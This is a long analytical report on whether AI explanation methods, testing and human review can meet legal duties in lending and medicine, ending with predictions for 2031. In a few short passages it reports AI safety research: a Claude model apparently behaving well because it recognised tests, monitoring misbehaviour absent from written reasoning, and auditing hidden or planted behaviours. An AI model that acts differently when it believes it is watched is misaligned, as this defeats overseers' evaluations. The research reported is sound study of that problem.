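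The validator can do the most with these methods, provided the bank or hospital has access to the model's weights. Lindsey and colleagues had this access because they were studying their own company's model. The customer of a closed model can't inspect its neurons and must rely on what the vendor chooses to report. With an open-weight model, a validator can use probes to look for known problems, and neurons or features to find unexpected ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received additional training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

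Most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A lender that claims to have made its model forget applicants' ethnicity should expect a validator to check whether that information is also only hidden.

### What a validation file would need

The April 2026 guidance on models excludes generative AI, so American banks have no guidance on how much of this evidence is enough. A validator who wanted to rely on an internal explanation, rather than just use it as a source of ideas, would reasonably ask how complete it is, how often it is wrong and whether someone else would get the same result.

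The developer should measure an explanation's completeness by estimating how much of the output its named parts account for. The error nodes in an attribution graph and the remainder in a concept model both allow this estimate. The developer should report that share for a random sample of real cases, including those where the method failed, because hand-picked successes would look excellent even if the method worked only a quarter of the time. The report also has to cover what the method doesn't try to explain, such as why the model attends to some tokens more than others.

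Measuring a method's error rates requires cases where the right answer is known. Researchers can create them by training some models with a hidden rule, such as refusing applicants from certain postcodes, and mixing them with models that don't have it. Auditors who don't know which models have the rule then use the method, and their results give its sensitivity and specificity, as for a diagnostic test. The hidden-flaw experiment was a start, but Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they began their study of unfaithful reasoning with a clear guess about what they would find. A blind test should also include auditors using simpler tools for comparison, given how sparse autoencoders performed. Planted rules may be easier to find than those a model learns from old lending data, so the test would probably overestimate the method's accuracy.

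Repeatability depends partly on the analysts, because researchers name and group the features by hand, and two analysts could interpret the same graph differently. The developer should have several analysts work separately on the same cases, then repeat the exercise with a newly trained set of features, a reworded loan file and the next version of the model. The developer should also run the method on a copy of the network with random weights, a check taken from Adebayo and colleagues' work on heat maps. The usual overall scores for sparse autoencoders are often not enough to show that their features reflect anything the network has learned.

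The same requirements apply to written reasoning but are easier to meet. A validator can delete or alter a stated reason, plant a misleading suggestion, or ask for the decision several times, then count how often the text and the decision change together. For a loan file with named fields, a bank could run thousands of these tests overnight. The results would show how reliable the model's stated reasons are on average for that type of file, which a supervisor can assess, but would not guarantee that the reasons given to any one applicant are true.

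## Can testing, monitoring and human review stand in for explanation?

A bank or hospital that can't explain a deep network can still measure the network's accuracy, watch for changes and have people check its outputs. These controls can often show that a model works well enough to use. They are much less useful to someone who wants to dispute a decision, and human review may be weaker than regulators assume in rules that rely on it.

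### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. But treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these participants developed more lung cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

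*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) suggests that doctors could trust a diagnostic network on grounds similar to those on which they trust a drug. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, and trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts examined it. The paper recommends that regulators focus on how well a device performs when its intended users operate it, with well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. It warns that post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works, and that requiring them could push developers towards less accurate models for tasks such as reading images.

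*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge that preferring interpretable models to more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable models, which gives designers a reason to build them. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases. If a black box is right in 95% of cases but doctors follow it only half the time, they will be right in about 87.5%. They would do better if they always followed an interpretable model that is right in 92%. But a hospital can find out how doctors respond only by testing both models with them, so this argument also supports Babic and colleagues' call for trials.

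### What a drug trial establishes

A randomised drug trial compares outcomes in patients who get the drug with outcomes in those who don't. The usual validation study of a network measures accuracy by comparing its outputs with known answers. It doesn't show whether patients do better when doctors use the network, since doctors may ignore its good advice or follow its mistakes. Babic and colleagues note that most medical AI had reached the American market without a clinical trial, because the 510(k) procedure doesn't usually require one. The drug analogy therefore supports testing AI more strictly than American regulators usually have.

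A model can also make accurate predictions that are unsafe to use for a particular decision. Researchers found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But using the model to decide who needed intensive care would have put those patients in danger, and a test on the hospital's own records would not have revealed the problem. Regulators could limit a model to the decisions for which its maker has tested it, just as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Someone would still have to notice that predicting deaths under current care is different from deciding who needs care. The researchers noticed because they looked at how asthma affected the prediction.

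Conditions also change after approval. This affects drugs too, since bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials. But a drug's molecule stays the same, whereas a model can suddenly become less accurate because its vendor updates it or a hospital replaces an X-ray machine. A validation study therefore needs to be followed by monitoring.

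Monitoring works best when outcomes are known quickly. A hospital can often confirm a diagnosis of pneumonia within days, whereas back-testing a credit model is slow and leaves out everyone the lender refused. The closest equivalent to a drug trial would be approving a random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse. Suppose a lender does this for 200 people with a predicted default rate of 30%, and only 30 of them (15%) default. The model then probably overestimates this group's risk by a wide margin. The lender bears the losses from such an experiment, which is a reason to keep the loans small.

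### The Bank for International Settlements proposal

In a September 2025 paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a detailed plan for accepting other controls in place of some explainability. It is an occasional paper, so it isn't official policy of the Bank for International Settlements. Under the plan, explainability would remain the normal requirement. For critical activities, supervisors could require inherently interpretable models or sufficiently informative explanations of black boxes, if necessary from several methods. Financial firms would set a standard for each use, with higher standards where customers or supervisors need reasons or where errors would have serious consequences. Developers who chose a complex model might have to show how much better it performs than simpler ones in various scenarios.

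A complex model that fell short of the standard could get a waiver if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. The gap in explainability would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. The firm would also have to adopt safeguards such as those in the table. The last column lists problems that each safeguard could easily miss.

| Safeguard | What it involves | What it could miss |
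|---|---|---|
| Stability tests | Frequent checks, including by third parties, that outputs stay consistent as conditions vary | A model that is consistently wrong |
| Monitoring | Continuing checks on the model's outputs | Errors that were there from the start |
| Human oversight | People who supervise the model, along with stronger data governance and risk management | Errors that look plausible |
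| Circuit breakers | Automatic stops in extreme or unexpected conditions | Slow deterioration |

For uses that could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would also have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a relevant flaw.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find capital requirements harder to deal with. A ban on complex models would discourage banks from developing ones that might manage risk better. As a compromise, supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk and exposure, or apply a stricter output floor. Under Basel III's output floor, the risk-weighted assets that a bank calculates with its own models can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives £100 million and the bank's network gives £60 million, the bank has to use £72.5 million. If the floor were raised to 85%, it would have to use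 £85 million. The stricter floor would further limit how far an undetected error could reduce the capital the bank must hold, though it wouldn't make the network more accurate.

The paper gives no figures for "significantly better" or for a "limited" gap. In the earlier comparison of credit models, the best deep network was slightly better than boosted trees at ranking borrowers. A bank could call that difference significant and its supervisor could disagree. The size of an explainability gap is even harder to settle because there is no agreed way to measure it. The paper also leaves open how often firms must test, what should trigger an automatic stop and how long a waiver lasts. It calls for guidelines to cover simple explanations and complaint procedures for customers, but doesn't address whether a waiver would relax them.

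Regulators differ on how well firms must understand the models they use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that under the United Arab Emirates' guidelines, a third-party model is unfit for purpose if the firm using it doesn't fully understand it. That rule would be demanding elsewhere, since half the firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used. The American guidance of April 2026 is more permissive than the waiver in one respect, because a bank can use benchmarking as evidence of soundness without having to show that its network is significantly better.

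Automatic stops suit trading better than lending. The Bank of England is exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A trading system can lose money within seconds, so software can detect the loss and halt the system. A credit model that wrongly refuses a group of good borrowers causes no visible loss, so nothing would trigger the switch.

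### Utah's staged review of acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The system analyses clinical information and photographs of the face, and can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. It doesn't prescribe oral medication or treat severe acne.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how physician review will loosen in stages. For the first 100 patients, a licensed physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample once a week. Trust in the system therefore depends on its record with patients. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its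 recommendations in real cases.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious mistake in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients with no serious mistake, the upper limit falls to 0.6%. Problems that affect a small group are harder to find. Suppose five of the first 100 patients have dark skin, and the system chooses badly for 20% of such patients. It would still have about a one in three chance of making no mistake with any of the five. Weekly sampling has a similar weakness. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, fewer than one in five weekly samples of 20 will include a wrong one.

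Another Utah pilot, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, will loosen review only if physicians agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. That allows at most four disagreements. Nolla's reported 96% might not meet that standard, though choosing a new treatment takes more judgement than renewing an old one. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a physician who sees the system's choice first may just go along with it. The State of Utah uses a better benchmark in slides on a third pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. It reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

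That result didn't settle whether the evidence was sufficient. In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since added more pilots.

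Companies also have a financial reason to reduce review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, which won't pay for much of a physician's time. The state has kept one strong incentive for safety, because the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. The agreement also makes clear that Utah isn't endorsing the technology.

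Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, one of Babic's co-authors, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Even if the pilot succeeds, it will provide little evidence for using the same approach for pneumonia or loans, because patients can usually see within weeks whether an acne cream is working, and a poor choice of cream seldom does lasting damage.

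### Do human reviewers catch errors?

Human review is part of both the Bank for International Settlements proposal and Utah's pilots, but some regulators doubt it is enough. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider retaining overall accountability more important. In June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). The law firm Freshfields explains that the FSB lists six forms of oversight, from human approval of every decision to much lighter arrangements. A firm should choose among them based partly on how risky, autonomous and explainable the system is.

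The best evidence on reviewers, from the experiments described earlier, supports these doubts. In one experiment, people corrected only about 40% of the wrong advice. Published evidence on loan officers is limited. If they caught the same share of errors, and a model wrongly refused 50 people in every 1,000 applications, about 30 of those refusals would still stand. Time pressure could make the results worse, since an officer who reviews 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

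Banks could measure how often officers catch errors by adding files with known errors to their normal work. If a bank plants 50 files in which a debt appears twice and officers find 20, the catch rate for that type of error is roughly 40%. The share of decisions that officers override is much less informative, because a low share could mean either that the model is usually right or that officers aren't checking carefully.

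Human review also depends partly on the explanations it is supposed to replace. Without an explanation, an officer has to check the whole file for mistakes. A misleading explanation would lead the officer to check the wrong figure, so review can't fully make up for untested explanations.

### Does the law need a justification instead?

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that technical explanations often don't give consumers what the law promises. He draws on a philosophical distinction between how someone reached a conclusion and the reasons that support it. For example, a judge may start with a hunch but has to defend the verdict with facts and law. Górski wants credit decisions to meet a similar standard of justification.

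Górski gives the example of an explanation that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. Even if this is accurate, the applicant still doesn't know whether the lender had any right to count age against them, which a justification would have to address. The Consumer Credit Directive provides part of the test by requiring lenders to base their assessments on information about the consumer's finances that is relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate. Górski warns that without a justification, companies can comply formally with transparency rules while consumers gain nothing of substance.

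This is a good criticism of relying on SHAP charts, and it addresses a real gap in the European rights to an explanation, which don't require a lender to show that its policy is reasonable. But a justification without a faithful explanation could be misleading. Suppose a network refuses an applicant mainly because of their postcode, and the lender defends the refusal by pointing to their high debt. The debt may be real and a lawful reason to refuse a loan, but it isn't why the network refused this one. The lender has to know which factor the network used before it can justify using it. Górski reads the right to an explanation as covering both the technical explanation and the legal justification, so the title overstates the disagreement.

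### Why an average is not a reason

Even a correct accuracy figure can be useless to someone who wants to challenge a decision. Suppose a lender's model makes the right decision for 950 of 1,000 applicants. It refuses 100 people, 30 of whom should have been approved, and approves 20 who should have been refused. The model is 95% accurate, but 30% of its refusals are wrong. A refused applicant cannot tell from either percentage whether their own refusal was wrong.

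Suppose one of them was refused because their file included a debt owed by someone with the same name. The lender's validation study probably wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it tests how the model performs on the data it receives, and an error in one file barely affects the average. A notice that lists "amount of debt" as the reason wouldn't prove that the decision was wrong, but it would give the applicant something to check and correct.

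A patient and doctor both want the right diagnosis, and another test can often correct a network's mistake without anyone knowing how the network made it. Babic and colleagues accept using an interpretable model, even if it is less accurate, when a decision raises questions of fairness, such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. A loan refusal is more like allocating dialysis machines than detecting an irregular heartbeat, because the applicant has an interest in fair treatment as well as an accurate prediction.

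Babic and colleagues also suggest letting people see what a model would output for different inputs. A lender could offer refused applicants a page where they change their debt or income and see the new decision. Some might use it to work out what to lie about, so the lender would need to verify the figures in any new application. The page would give applicants counterfactuals that the lender has tested, but these are a form of explanation rather than a substitute for one.

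### Which duties a substitute can meet

Testing can meet most of the duties concerning whether a product works. The FDA already clears diagnostic networks based on their performance and labelling, and better trials would make that approach more convincing. If software doesn't qualify for the FDA exemption because doctors can't review the basis for its advice, its maker can apply to sell it as a device and rely on test results. American law therefore accepts testing in place of an explanation, provided the FDA reviews the product. Comparing outcomes across groups can also reveal discrimination.

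American supervisory guidance gives banks plenty of freedom to use testing and monitoring in place of a theory of how a model works. EU capital rules give them less, because a bank's estimates must be plausible and intuitive as well as accurate. A waiver like the one Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose would probably require changing the EU rules.

Testing and monitoring cannot replace the reasons that lenders owe applicants. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for the particular refusal, and the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive treat human intervention as an additional right. Human review can help lenders meet this duty if an officer reassesses the application and makes a real decision, because the officer can then give their own reasons. Even then, the lender may still have to explain the model's part in the decision under the American commentary on borderline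 scores and the European directive, both described earlier.

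## How far might explanation methods and regulation converge by the end of 2031?

Testing can't supply the reasons that lenders must give applicants, so a lender that wants to rely on a deep network in 2031 will need better explanation methods, easier rules or a network simple enough to explain. Five years is long enough for a lot of research but short for lawmaking. Past experience suggests that research on how to measure the quality of explanations is about as slow as lawmaking.

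### What DARPA's programme achieved in four years

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and 2016, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) briefed prospective applicants on its three strands: models that are easier to explain, interfaces for presenting explanations, and the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, described the goal as AI that its users could understand and "appropriately" trust. That means trusting a system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong, as hospitals also want their doctors to do.

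Eleven teams developed explanation techniques, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA first planned to have the developers test their techniques on one of two common problems, but decided it would learn more from a wide range. This suited a young field but made the techniques harder to compare. The psychology team was supposed to produce a computational model of explanation and check it against the other teams' results. That proved too ambitious, so the team produced descriptive models instead.

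Some of the techniques worked well. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, the programme's manager, describes one that checks whether an image network is using the same kind of evidence as in training, and corrects some of the network's mistakes. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. This was a surprise, because DARPA had assumed that developers would have to give up accuracy for explainability. Another technique explained a diagnosis of collapsed lung by showing similar images from the training data. Radiologists who used it were better at predicting the model's answer than at predicting the condition itself. They had learned something about the model, but a doctor also needs to know when its answer is wrong.

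About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, most of them online and unsupervised. According to Turek's slides, participants preferred AI that explained its decisions, but explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. The slides also report that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. The later clinical trials mostly suggest the opposite, and they deserve more weight for medicine because they tested clinicians on medical cases and reported how often wrong advice misled them.

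When the programme ended, its managers concluded that no single solution suited every user. They thought software that automatically adapts its explanation to a doctor, a patient or a review board was far beyond the state of the art. They also wanted well-established measures of how effective an explanation is. Five years later, researchers still haven't agreed on how to measure faithfulness. If the next five years are similar, researchers will have many more methods by 2031 and better experiments on them, but regulators will still have no accepted standard to cite.

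### How fast the law moves

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and lawyers argued about its right to an explanation for almost nine years, until the Dun & Bradstreet judgment of February 2025. The American guidance on bank models lasted fifteen years, from April 2011 to April 2026, while deep learning went from a research topic to a common commercial tool.

Regulators have moved faster when loosening or delaying rules. The CFPB's circular on complex credit models lasted about three years. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for credit scoring were due to start.

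| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 17 April 2026 | New US guidance on bank models |
| 21 July 2026 | US credit rule drops the effects test |
| 20 November 2026 | EU Consumer Credit Directive applies |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado's law on automated decisions due to start |
| 1 May 2027 | Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect |
| Autumn 2027 | FDA's target for draft guidance on generative AI |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act duties begin for credit scoring |
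| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act duties begin for medical devices |

Supervisors and courts will have more than three years after August 2028 to work out what the new duties mean in practice by the end of 2031, but that may not be enough. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment came six years and nine months after the GDPR began to apply. At that pace, the first equivalent judgment on the Consumer Credit Directive would arrive in August 2033.

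### Published predictions and how they stand

The best-known prediction comes from Amodei's April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. According to the essay, Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bets strongly that within five to ten years, interpretability will work like an MRI scan, reliably diagnosing problems even in very advanced AI. That range runs from April 2030 to April 2035, so the bet might not be settled by the end of 2031.

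The 2027 goal isn't due yet, but Anthropic doesn't seem close to it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has shifted towards research likely to help with safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now wants to monitor misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey calls for urgent work to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity, which suggests these tools can't yet catch most problems reliably.

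The goal is also hard to check, because Amodei didn't define "reliably" or "most". Even if Anthropic met it, a lender might gain little. A tool that detects nine out of ten faulty models would greatly help a validator, but a lender couldn't necessarily use it to tell an applicant why a sound model rejected their application.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already lowered its aims by December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that month, describes the team's disappointment with ambitious attempts, its own and others', to reverse-engineer networks. Nearly complete reverse-engineering "still feel[s] far out of reach". The team doesn't rule it out, but now prefers to start with simple methods and measure them on specific tasks. According to the summary of an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, is even more pessimistic and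 thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

A year later, this assessment looks mostly right, since Anthropic has also changed direction, although renewed research on individual neurons is some evidence against it. Google DeepMind also saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough for the most advanced systems. Developers have since built larger interpretable models, but these still contain many more unknown concepts than known ones.

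The modest approach may suit lenders better. One task Google DeepMind proposes is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop a model from doing something unwanted. If the prompt is a loan file and the unwanted behaviour is a refusal, the answer is a counterfactual explanation. Researchers can also learn something important about a model with only a very incomplete understanding of it. Anthropic's researchers, for example, suspected that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. When they suppressed this recognition with a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

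AI researchers in general were also doubtful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 and asked whether users of typical advanced systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only about 20% thought this more likely than not. Nothing since then suggests that the majority was too pessimistic.

In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 76% of the banks expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031, but only 18% had fully operational processes for governing it (Gibson, 2026, *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*). FT Longitude conducted the survey with SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI products to banks and so have an interest in showing that demand is growing and controls are lacking. The 2031 forecast is still plausible for small loans, which some European banks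 already approve or refuse automatically.

### Will AI speed up the research?

AI systems now do part of the work of AI researchers, so progress may be faster than past rates suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If success on each task were independent, agents could have finished a project of three such tasks about one time in 80 in March and one in ten in October. Task completion rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

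Agents do especially well when software can score the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on public tests. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on larger models. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't help.

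Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public tests for them already existed. No such test exists for whether an explanation is faithful. An agent that tried to maximise users' approval instead would learn to write convincing explanations, which could make matters worse. The nearest substitute would be a large, realistic set of credit models with planted rules, on which agents could test thousands of explanation methods. Building one could well help the field more than any new method people design in the meantime.

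Faster research also doesn't shorten the testing and consultation that follow. Suppose a new explanation method takes one year to develop, one year to test with doctors, and two years to get through public consultation and into a regulator's guidance. If AI makes development ten times faster, the total falls from 4 years to 3.1. AI could also help regulators draft guidance and read comments, but studies that track patients' recoveries or borrowers' defaults would still have to wait for those outcomes. Meanwhile, the same agents will help build larger and more complicated models that are harder to explain.

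### If the methods get good enough

Explanation methods come closest to meeting legal requirements in ordinary lending. A lender can already test a counterfactual by rerunning its model, and with enough computation it can usually find factors that stay near the top of a SHAP ranking. Computation will almost certainly be cheaper in 2031. But research can't settle which comparison group to use. A regulator would have to choose one, which it could do in a paragraph of the commentary to Regulation B.

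Explaining networks that read raw bank transactions will take more work, because lenders would first have to agree on groups of transactions that customers recognise as reasons for a decision. This looks achievable by 2031, since it needs careful engineering more than it needs a scientific breakthrough.

Bank validators have a harder problem, because the impossibility results for common explanation methods will still hold. Developers can avoid some of these results, but only by restricting the network.

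*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising new method for explaining language models. The method trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. The descriptions can reveal traits of a user that the model has inferred from context, such as gender or occupation. A validator would want to know, for example, whether a credit model has inferred an applicant's sex from a list of purchases.

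However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. As with a probe, a description that mentions the applicant's sex doesn't prove that sex affected the decision. Still, in a realistic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the method to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents with other tools. By 2031, methods like this could be a normal part of validating language models, at least at banks with access to the models' weights.

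In medicine, better explanation methods will probably help manufacturers and hospital auditors before they help doctors. None of the explanations in the trials described earlier reliably helped doctors reject wrong predictions, although the trials tested older models. A future system might do better if it showed doctors the evidence against its diagnosis, but showing this would require a trial in which the system is sometimes wrong.

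### If regulators accept less, or something else

American bank supervision has moved furthest toward convergence. The April 2026 guidance accepts benchmarking in place of a theory for some models and does not cover generative AI. This has narrowed the gap between what explanation methods can do and what supervisors ask for, but it has not improved understanding of the models.

The same is partly true of American medicine, where the FDA already judges image-reading networks by their performance. The proposal to end model cards for health record software would go further by also removing information about testing. Regulators can protect patients if they accept good trials in place of an explanation, but not if they require neither.

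Lending is different because Congress wrote the duty to give specific reasons into ECOA, so the CFPB can stop enforcing it or interpret it loosely but can't repeal it. In Europe, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment and the Consumer Credit Directive have made the law on lending stricter. European lawmakers have been willing to postpone duties, but so far they have not been willing to drop the right to reasons.

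The waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose is a more careful way for regulators to accept less explainability. It could work for bank supervision, where the supervisor can demand more tests. It would work poorly for refusal notices, because the applicant would lose an explanation while the bank received most of the benefit.

### If firms keep to models they can explain

Many lenders have little reason to use a black-box model, because neural networks restricted to be interpretable are usually almost as accurate on tables of named inputs. The European banks in the ECB's workshops show that firms don't always choose the most complex technique, but most of these banks use tree-based models and would have to move to more interpretable ones to get readable reasons.

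This restraint seems to have limits. In the survey that Gibson describes, 63% of banking leaders would be willing to use a black box if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable model. On ordinary loan files, the gain may be too small to justify using one, but Nubank's results with raw transactions will probably make black boxes more attractive to lenders. Lenders could still keep some of the gain by feeding readable forecasts like Slope's into an additive model, though nobody has yet published a good estimate of how much.

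EU capital rules give banks the strongest reason to keep using simple models, because a bank cannot lower its capital requirement with a model its supervisor rejects. In medicine, simple models can work for laboratory results and other tabular data, but no one is likely to give up deep networks for reading scans. Concept networks lost accuracy on melanoma images. The maker of a teaching tool might accept that loss, but a hospital would have trouble defending it to a patient whose cancer the simpler network missed.

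### What could drive them apart

The gap will widen if lenders move to language models faster than validators learn to test them. Of the banks in Gibson's account, 82% already use generative AI for some kind of decision-making, and 92% have at least one language model that was developed or runs outside their formal governance. The second figure may include harmless tools for drafting emails. But if a model outside formal governance influences a refusal, the bank may not know that it has something to explain. The problem would get worse if models' written reasoning became less informative, because most banks can obtain no other account of a closed model's decision.

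American and European rules could also keep diverging. A global bank might build one system that meets the stricter European standard, which would help American customers too. It might equally use its best model only in the American market.

If a widely used model were found to have refused thousands of creditworthy people for a reason not disclosed in their rejection notices, legislators would probably demand tests of explanations within months. Several years of good performance would weaken that demand, as doctors and supervisors got used to trusting models they can't explain.

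### Six predictions for 31 December 2031

These probabilities are editorial judgements and don't come from any published forecast. Readers will be able to look up whether each prediction came true.

1. **Regulation B will still require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing consumer credit, with no exemption for complex models: 90%.** The duty is in the statute, and the CFPB left it alone when it rewrote other parts of the regulation in 2026. The remaining risk is mostly a special rule for AI. A CFPB proposal to treat a standard SHAP list as automatically sufficient would lower the probability sharply.

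2. **A US federal agency will have guidance or a rule in force that tells lenders to validate the post hoc explanations behind their refusal notices: 30%.** The present CFPB withdrew the circular that came closest, and the banking agencies didn't replace it. But a new administration could take office in January 2029 and would have almost three years to restore the circular. The result of the 2028 presidential election will change this estimate more than any research finding.

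3. **The Court of Justice will have ruled on what an explanation must contain under Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive or Article 86 of the AI Act: 40%.** The pace of the GDPR cases suggests a later date. On the other hand, lawyers now have two judgments to build on, and far more refused borrowers can use the new right. A national court that refers a suitable case before the end of 2029 would raise the probability to about 80%.

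4. **A banking supervisor in the US, Britain, Canada or the EU will have issued final rules or guidance that expressly accept a less explainable model in return for better performance and extra safeguards: 30%.** Pérez-Cruz and colleagues have provided a plan, and banks would welcome it. But American banks already have much of this freedom without an explicit exchange, and for capital models the EU would probably have to change its law. A formal consultation on such a waiver would raise the estimate above 50%.

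5. **During 2031 the FDA will have authorised at least one image-reading AI device whose public summary describes no explanation of individual outputs: 95%.** This is normal practice now, and the trials of heat maps give the agency little reason to change it. The estimate would fall if several large randomised trials found that some kind of explanation helped doctors reject wrong predictions.

6. **A financial or medical regulator in the US, Britain or the EU will have publicly accepted an account of a large language model's internal computation as sufficient, by itself, to explain its decisions about individuals: 5%.** Tracing still fails on most prompts, and the leading laboratories have turned to more limited goals. The probability isn't lower because AI agents might improve the methods very quickly. It would rise to perhaps 20% if, by 2029, independent auditors could find nine out of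 ten planted rules in full-sized models without knowing in advance which models had them.
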